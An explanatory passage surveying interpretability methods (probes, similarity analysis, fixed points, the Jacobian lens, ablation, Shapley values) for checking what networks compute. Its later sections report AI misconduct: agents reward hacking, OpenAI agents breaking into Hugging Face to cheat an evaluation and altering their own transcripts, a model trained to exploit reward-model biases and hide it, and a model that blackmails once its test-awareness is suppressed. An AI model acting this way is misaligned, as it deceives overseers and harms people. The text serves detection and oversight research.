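The researcher's choice of λ affects how many features the autoencoder uses. Suppose it could rebuild some activations from two features of strength 1 with an error of 0.3, or from ten features of strength 0.5 with an error of 0.05. Training favors the option with the lower total of error plus λ times the summed strengths. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.5 and 0.55, which favors two features. At λ = 0.05 they are 0.4 and 0.3, which favors ten. The researcher also chooses how many features are available, which Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*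 likens to a knob that sets the resolution.

Sparse autoencoders have found features that unit-by-unit study missed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that they found additional curve features at orientations the ten curve detectors do not cover, and that they split some polysemantic units into simpler parts. But sparse autoencoders also find readable-looking features in networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, and merely rewording the input may change a feature.

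### The 2026 dispute over single units

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had abandoned single units because they had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who led the curve-detector study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, and they interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now points out that no later unit recovers the car feature from that combination. Cammarata also blames the network's architecture for making its last layer hard to interpret. When the network was retrained with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret.

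Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. Units in many of them can be negative or positive, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project had rated about 1.7% of units as interpretable. Cammarata thinks units seem to respond to unrelated things mostly because their jobs grow during training. One unit began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself" as well. The 90% is rough, as Cammarata acknowledges, and depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

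A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), put labels through something like the full procedure. AI agents wrote descriptions of units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. From a description alone, a second model could tell passages that excited the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text seldom comes close to a unit's subject. In a harder test, the agents wrote passages that excited units more than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. In another harder test, the researchers removed a unit and substituted activations simulated from its description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage, though only for strong activations. It is a replacement test that uses an English sentence instead of the hand-built circuit.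 Tigges and colleagues accept that some units really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) focuses on what a unit adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the probability of "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the sampled cases, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many units, but the units involved generally represented related concepts.

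Such readings would be of little use if every prediction depended on most of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP units give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token with only a 2.9% rise in loss. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. That is too many labels for a person to read when following a single word, even if each label is clear.

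Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead. The need for compression is much greater there, since a stream with a few thousand dimensions carries the output of every layer, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about units, and sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the stream. However, the curve features missing from InceptionV1's units are some evidence that features can be spread across units too, at least in that network.

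Whether most units are readable affects what a check can establish. If they are, an investigator can test claims on the model itself by removing a labelled unit and measuring the effect. If features are in superposition, removing one unit disturbs several features at once, so the investigator has to work through a sparse autoencoder. Any conclusion is then about the autoencoder's reconstruction, and whatever it fails to reconstruct, which could include a hidden trigger, stays unexamined.

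Readable units would not rule out a hidden trigger either. A model with a million units has two million poles, and if 3% are unexplained, that leaves 60,000. The labels also come from text that somebody chose to run. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to anticipate bad behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A unit with one main job on ordinary text may have another on an input that no collection contains. "One main job" is also not a specification, because it does not fix the unit's activation on any particular input, which a proof would need. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole models piece by piece. It now prioritises work that can help with safety problems within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal (Lindsey,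 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

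## Reading activity across many units

The bank's lending model could represent ethnicity even if no single unit were selective for it. Several hundred units might each respond slightly more to one group than to another, and a later layer could add up these differences into a clear signal. Neuroscientists see the same problem in the cortex, where a population of cells can jointly carry information that no single cell carries reliably. Their methods for such cases use a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each cell, so they work just as well on a table of a network's activations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) place decoding and the geometry of population activity at Marr's algorithmic level.

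### Decoding and linear probes

A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. To find out whether a region distinguishes faces from houses, a researcher records voxel patterns while a volunteer looks at pictures of both, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of pattern apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new patterns, the region's activity carries information about the difference. Neuroscientists call this decoding, or multivoxel pattern analysis.

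A linear probe does the same with one layer of a network:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the property is present. With activations (1, 0.5), weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1 and p is 0.73. Training changes only w and b, not the network. A simpler method, difference in means, requires no training. The investigator averages the activations over examples with the property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and uses the result as w.

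The investigator then has to test the probe on examples not used to fit it. A linear probe on a layer of 4,096 units can fit almost any set of 4,097 examples perfectly, even with labels chosen by coin toss, so its accuracy on those examples shows nothing.

Held-out examples can still mislead if they share something with the training set. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe meant to read parts of speech from a language model could learn that "walk" goes with "verb", without using anything the model represents about grammar. It would then pass a test on new sentences that contain the same words.

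Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The investigator gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and relabels the whole text accordingly. Then the investigator trains the same kind of probe on the random labels and calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

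This selectivity is a property of a probe, unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 27 percentage points. One that scores 98% and 93% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small multilayer networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech. On a harder grammatical task, the multilayer probes were more accurate, and the researchers could make them more selective by giving up a little accuracy.

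Control tasks can misjudge a probe because they assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. Each label depends on the word, and a language model's activations carry the word's identity, so part of a good control score may come from the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by adding a prompt to the model scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

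A more useful control tests for the specific shortcut the investigator suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the average gap was 0.26 in the Qwen 2.5 model and 0.28 in the Llama 3.1 model.

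### Looking for a forbidden variable

The bank could train a probe on each layer of its lending model to predict applicants' ethnicity. If 80% of past applicants belong to one group, a probe has to beat 80% accuracy, because it could reach that by always guessing that group.

If a probe predicts an applicant's ethnicity from a later layer better than a baseline does, this shows that the layer could use ethnicity, but not that any layer does. An applicant's postcode is often correlated with ethnicity, so the information may already be in the input, and the early layers may merely pass it along.

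In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested whether information readable from a model's activations is used in different tasks. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named, and set four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, and detect whether the passage switches language partway through. The language's name was readable from the activations at similar rates in all four. The researchers then replaced the direction for the true language with the direction for another, for example replacing Spanish with French. This changed the answers in the first two tasks on essentially every trial, and "García Márquez" became "Hugo". But the model still continued Spanish passages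 in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

The name could be decoded in four tasks, but the model used it in two. The model must also have represented the language in some other form, because it still continued in Spanish. Likewise, if the bank removed the direction its probe had found and the decisions stayed the same, the model might still be using ethnicity in a form the probe had missed.

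A probe that fails is no proof of absence either. Imagine two units that are each either +1 or −1, and an applicant who belongs to the protected group exactly when the signs differ. Both groups then have the same average activations, (0, 0), if all four combinations are equally common. Training leaves a linear probe with weights of zero, and it gives every applicant a probability of 50%. Yet the next layer needs only two units to recover the variable:

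max(0, a₁ − a₂) + max(0, a₂ − a₁)

The sum is 0 when the signs match and 2 when they differ. A more flexible probe would find the pattern, but flexible probes also memorise more easily.

The bank can realistically establish that certain kinds of probe, trained on a certain number of applications, did no better than the baseline at any layer. This result would be more convincing if the same procedure found ethnicity in a second copy of the model deliberately trained to use it. To show that the model uses a variable, investigators need to change it and watch the output, as neuroscientists do with lesions and stimulation in a brain. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation biases* that many neuroscientists call a pattern of activity a representation only if the information can be reliably decoded from it and altering the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

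### Comparing whole representations

A probe can only test for a property that someone has specified, but sometimes the question is broader. For example, the bank may want to know whether a model it approved still works the same way after its engineers retrain it on newer data. If they started from fresh random weights, comparing the old and new versions unit by unit won't work, because the same feature will probably end up in different units.

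Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their units, so the networks can differ in size. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to relate brain recordings to one another and to computer models. The investigator shows both networks the same stimuli and, within each network, calculates how different the activations are for every pair of stimuli, often as 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations. The results form a dissimilarity matrix for each network, and the investigator then correlates the two matrices.

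With three stimuli there are three pairs:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Cat and lorry | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 |

The values differ but their order is the same. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Every d is 0 here, so ρ = 1, the highest possible score. Three pairs are far too few for this to mean much, since two unrelated orderings of three items agree one time in six. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 pairs.

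Even a perfect score on thousands of pairs would not show which mechanism a network uses. Network A might recognise lorries by their wheels and network B by the road underneath. As long as every lorry in the test set is on a road, both networks will place lorries far from cats and dogs.

Centred kernel alignment is a close relative that researchers often use on artificial networks. Let X and Y be the tables of activations from two networks (or two layers) on the same inputs, after subtracting each unit's average. The simplest version is

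CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if somebody rotates either set of activations or multiplies them all by a constant. Gurnee and colleagues used it to compare the layers of a language model in terms of the directions associated with words. The layers fell into three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end.

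Other geometric measures describe the surfaces that population activity traces out as a stimulus varies. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews uses of this approach in brains and artificial networks, from perception to the control of movement.

### When similarity scores mislead

Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. One was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was hard because it was highly non-linear. The network reported both perfectly, including on new inputs, and both mattered equally for its task. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%.

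This imbalance also affects similarity analysis. The researchers found that networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar even to one another. In a further comparison, networks that computed several hard features resembled networks that computed only easy features more than they resembled each other.

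The original study, Lampinen and colleagues' *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), traced part of the imbalance to the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a non-linear feature can be computed in several ways that don't translate into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks.

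This is a serious problem for the bank. If the dissimilarity measure is squared distance, a feature with 5% of the variance contributes on average 5% of each entry in the matrix. A retrained model could lose that feature, or acquire a new one of the same size, and still score close to 1. A rule such as "refuse if the applicant is from this group and lives in that area" is the kind of non-linear feature that might account for little variance. A hidden trigger would contribute nothing unless the test inputs contained it.

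Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The pattern of activity in such a system reveals almost nothing about what it is computing. The geometry of activations is therefore not guaranteed to reveal a network's computations, though nobody suggests that ordinary training produces encrypted networks.

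Scores can also be too low. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained many recurrent networks on the same three tasks. The geometry of the networks' representations varied significantly with the architecture and with the function f that each unit applies. If the bank's engineers had changed either one along with the data, a low score might reflect the network's design rather than a change in how it makes decisions.

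Kriegeskorte now recommends comparing models of human vision using stimuli that the models classify differently. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?* (2026), an interview about a new review article, he points out that ordinary images of digits can't distinguish between rival models, because people and models all classify them almost perfectly. He and others therefore generate "controversial" stimuli, such as an ambiguous shape that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. They then show these stimuli to people and check which model's answers are closer to the people's answers.

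The same idea works for comparing an approved model with its successor. Starting from a real application, a search could adjust income, postcode and other entries until one model approves it and the other refuses it. Each such case is a concrete difference that a person can assess, whereas a similarity score of 0.97 doesn't show where the models differ. For the lorry networks, the search might find a lorry in a field. Some disagreements will involve applications that nobody would submit, so the search should be restricted to plausible ones. If it finds no disagreements, the models may still disagree on cases the search didn't cover.

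### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Decoding and similarity analysis treat activity as a set of snapshots, but in a recurrent network the computation may lie in how the state changes from one moment to the next. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, analyse these changes by looking for fixed points, where the state stops changing.

Let x be the state of the network, with one number per unit, and let F(x) be the rate at which the state changes. At a fixed point F(x) = 0. The method defines

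q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The investigator runs the network on its task, picks many of the states it passes through, and from each one adjusts x in small steps that lower q. The weights stay as they are. Some searches end at a true fixed point, and others end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero.

Minimising q finds both stable fixed points, called attractors, and saddles, which draw the state in along most directions and push it away along one or a few. Running the network until it settles would find only the attractors, because the state rarely stops at a saddle. Saddles often lie on the boundary between the states that lead to one attractor and those that lead to another.

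Sussillo and Barak's smallest example has just two state variables, which change at the rates

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at the fixed points (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Very close to a fixed point, the equations are almost linear, so the effect of a small disturbance is easy to work out. Near (0, 0), a disturbance grows in one direction at a rate of about 0.37 and shrinks in another at about 1.37, which makes that point a saddle. Near the other two points, every small disturbance dies away. The system therefore behaves like a switch with two settings, with the saddle between them.

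They then trained a network of 1,000 units to act as a three-bit memory, with three inputs and three outputs. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on an input should set the matching output to that value until the next pulse on the same input, and leave the other two outputs unchanged. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

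To check that the saddles mediated the switching, the researchers took one transition and gradually increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, and pulses above a certain size moved it across to the new memory.

This method comes closer than most to confirming intent, because the specification directly implies what the dynamics should be. A three-bit memory should have eight attractors, and a ninth would be an unintended state where the network might get stuck. But the search starts from only 600 states, so it can miss a fixed point that the network reaches only after an unusual sequence of inputs. The fixed points also depend on the network's current input. In another example, a network produced waves at 51 frequencies, and the analysis found a separate fixed point for each of the 51 input values.

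Fixed points may also be a better basis than geometry for comparing an approved network with a retrained one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the arrangement of fixed points varied far less between architectures than the representations did. Their comparison works only if the networks have the same number of fixed points, as the vast majority of theirs did. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* provides some biological support for comparing dynamics across individuals. It reports that activity in the motor cortex evolves in similar ways in different monkeys, and in different mice, when they make similar movements. The similarity was close enough to decode planned and ongoing movements across individuals.

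Because transformers lack a state of this kind, researchers who study today's language models mostly rely on forms of decoding.

### Probes for reward hacking

Developers urgently want to decode whether an AI agent is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that its trainers did not want, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests of AI agents. Its broad definition includes reciting a memorised solution when the instructions were to solve the problem, as well as recognising the situation as an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests.

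Transcripts alone may not be enough to catch misbehavior, because a model may tamper with them. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, and some of the models involved tried to alter their own transcripts. Having a second language model read every transcript is also slow and expensive, whereas a linear probe needs only one multiplication per unit.

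Goodfire found its direction by difference in means, using simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during a speed test. Another described a program that had cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Goodfire reports that its probes detect cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond the data used to build them.

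The passages support the label, since a direction found in code examples was also active for the same idea in ordinary prose. But both passages discuss cheating and neither is an instance of it, so the direction may represent the topic of gaming a metric rather than the act. Such a direction could be active when an agent cheats, when it reads a warning against cheating, and when it honestly reports that a test is broken. The right comparison set would contain transcripts in which the agent discusses cheating and then does the work properly.

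Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a probe is run on millions of transcripts. Goodfire mentions an investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a probe would wrongly flag about 481,000 of them. That could be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer look, such as a check by a slower monitor, but not if it counts as proof of misconduct. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating, and a flag can be useful for both purposes without being conclusive.

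### The Jacobian lens

A probe finds only what somebody has collected labels for. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, instead produces a ranked list of words for any activation in the residual stream. These are the words that the activation tends to make the model say later.

The method starts from a question about small changes. If a number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t went up slightly, how much would each number in the final layer change, at that position and every later one? The table of answers is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts:

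J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h is the residual stream. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's own output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U holds the model's output weights, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. It works fairly well in late layers but badly in early ones.

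Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, these swaps produced the correct answer for the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

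These lens directions carry little of the variance. Even the best combination of a few of them never accounted for more than 10%. In another test, the researchers built an ordinary probe for each unspoken intermediate concept and split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from feeding back into the lens directions. These results are an example, in a large language model, of what Lampinen and colleagues had warned about, that important computations might go unnoticed in low-variance components.

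The interpretation of the lens comes from neuroscience, though its mathematics does not. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when its representation enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into your head with the unnoticed adjustments that keep you upright. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions play a role similar to that of the workspace, because the model can report their contents and use them for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without them. They also note that a transformer, unlike the brain in this theory, has no clearly separate processors, and that its information moves forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops. They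 take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), but they are cautious about the parallel. About 25 lens directions can be active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Follow-up tests with lists of unrelated words lowered the estimate to about six separate ideas across all layers. Dehaene and Naccache also pointed out that evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into awareness, was missing. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network,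 they jumped to one country or the other.

Someone checking a model's intentions doesn't need to settle whether this amounts to a workspace. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda offers no strong opinion on that question, but he reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

Gurnee and colleagues used it to audit a model whose makers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither for the model that had it. However, the researchers knew in advance which two words to count. An auditor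 with an unfamiliar model would have to search long lists of words at every layer and position without knowing which ones mattered.

The lens can also reveal that a test is not measuring what it should. In 180 runs of a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, it never did, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for a set of such words, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, although it still refused in the other 167 runs.

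The lens could miss several kinds of problem. It has entries only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not show up at all. Methods that describe activations in free text, such as natural language autoencoders, can express longer ideas, but they take more compute and their descriptions are sometimes false. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to positions that distort the average, and their preliminary "J++ lens" reduces it by sorting activations into clusters and discarding the worst ones.

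Well-practised behaviour may bypass these directions altogether, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. Sonnet 4.5, for example, continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after its readable label for the language had changed to French. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. The lens might then show nothing unusual while the model misbehaved.

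## Removing and stimulating parts

Neuroscientists test whether a brain uses the activity they decode by studying what a person or animal can no longer do after a lesion, or by passing a small current through an electrode and watching what changes. If a lesion abolishes a behaviour, that is evidence that the behaviour needs the damaged part. Producing the behaviour by stimulating a part is evidence that activity there is enough to cause it when the rest of the brain is working.

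Stimulating a part can produce a behavior that would continue if the part were removed, and removing a part can stop a behavior that stimulating it wouldn't produce. Pressing the test button sets off a smoke alarm, but the alarm can detect smoke without the button. It can't do so without its battery, though the battery's role isn't specific to smoke.

### Choosing a replacement value

To ablate a unit, an investigator replaces its activation with another value. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input (resample ablation). These choices can give very different results.

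Suppose one unit in the bank's lending model has an activation of 7 for applicants whom the model approves and 5 for those it refuses. The model's final score is this activation minus 6, and a positive score means approval. If the two groups are the same size, the mean is 6. For an approved applicant, the options are:

| Replacement | Activation | Score | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | +1 | +1 |
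| Value from another approved applicant | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a refused applicant | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Setting the unit to zero produces a refusal six times as strong as any that occurs in practice, because the rest of the model relies on the unit staying near 6. Replacing its value with the mean, 6, removes the information and keeps the usual level, though this unit never takes that value. A value from another input is realistic on its own, but it carries that input's information, so the result depends on which input the investigator picked. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts, and they found that single replacements varied a great deal.

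The last column follows Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, who put all these methods on one scale. They take two inputs with opposite answers, x and x′, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the unit's two activations and Δ is its activation on x′ minus its activation on x. A dose of 1 leaves the unit alone, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite answer. Doses between −1 and 1 stay within the range that the two inputs themselves produce. With zeroing, the dose is whatever the unit's usual level happens to make it.

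Setting weights to zero sometimes gives much the same result as setting them to their mean. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, where they damaged small models to compare them with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. An investigator can only know this after trying both methods. An effect that appears only with zeroing probably reflects the loss of the average value more than the loss of information.

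### Double dissociation

If damage to one part of a network harms task X and spares task Y, the part may be specific to X, or X may just be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. To rule out difficulty as the only explanation, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) defines this as a lesion in one place that impairs X but not Y, and a lesion in another place that impairs Y but not X.

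The classic examples of double dissociation come from aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and drop grammatical words, but understand a good deal. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and have trouble understanding others. Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice, in which graded damage to a small network without such modules produced opposite deficits.

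An investigator has to choose where to make a lesion. Brain-imaging researchers find language areas by having volunteers read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same comparison on 18 language models. Removing the units that most preferred sentences badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while removing randomly chosen units did not. The random removal is an essential control because removing enough units of any kind will harm language. Similar tests for reasoning and social inference found specialised units in only some of the models.

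A double dissociation would also require a second set of units. Removing them would have to destroy another ability, such as arithmetic, but leave language intact, and removing the language units would have to leave arithmetic intact. This is hard to arrange in a language model because it receives arithmetic problems as text too.

### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Removing one part at a time fails when parts duplicate each other. Suppose a network's output is the larger of the activations of two identical units, A and B, and both activations are 1 whenever some behaviour occurs. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero brings the output to 0 and destroys the behaviour. Somebody who removed only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

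The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly, avoids this problem by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be removed.

| Order of removal | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For n parts, the value of part i is

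φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders in which the parts can be removed, S is the set of parts that remain after part i is removed, and v is the network's performance when only the listed parts work. If a network with no working parts scores 0, the values add up to the performance of the intact network.

The average loses some information. If the output were half of A plus half of B, each unit would again get 0.5, although removing either one would halve the output. The Shapley value is therefore best read alongside the results of single lesions. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because even ten parts have about 3.6 million orders, so researchers usually estimate it from a sample of them. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes the method for biological systems, and *Technical considerations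 of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies it to stroke patients.

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a network of 19 units that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing unit 0 alone had almost no effect on the score, but cutting only the unit's connection to itself, one of its 11 connections, did more damage than any other single lesion.

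This happened because unit 0 stood for "no action". An input, unit −4, excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that self-connection, unit 0 tended to win the competition with the other actions, and the player stood still while aliens shot at it. Cutting the connection from unit −4 as well restored the score, because it removed the excitation. Neuroscientists have reported such paradoxical lesion effects, where a second lesion undoes the harm of the first, in cats and people.

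Using 1,000 sampled orders, the Shapley analysis ranked unit 0 most important and traced its importance to the connection back to itself. It gave the connection from unit −4 a negative value, meaning that performance improved on average without it. Single lesions had shown nothing unusual about that connection. But with random orders, the analysis has already removed about half of the network by the time it reaches a given part, so these values describe badly damaged networks as much as the working one. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They learned why the player stood still by examining the units' activity.

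Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) ranked the 256 experts, or small MLPs, in the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B by their estimated contribution to arithmetic. They then tested the model on school mathematics problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single top-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

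### Compensation in language models

A and B in the example are exact copies, but in a language model, a later layer can make up for a missing one without being a copy of it. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in 2023 in a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and all later layers react.

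On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers may depend on the missing one. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these reactions restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that added 10 to the score would lower the score by only about 3.

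McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and left its cause open. The model they studied was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training, which other researchers had suggested as the cause.

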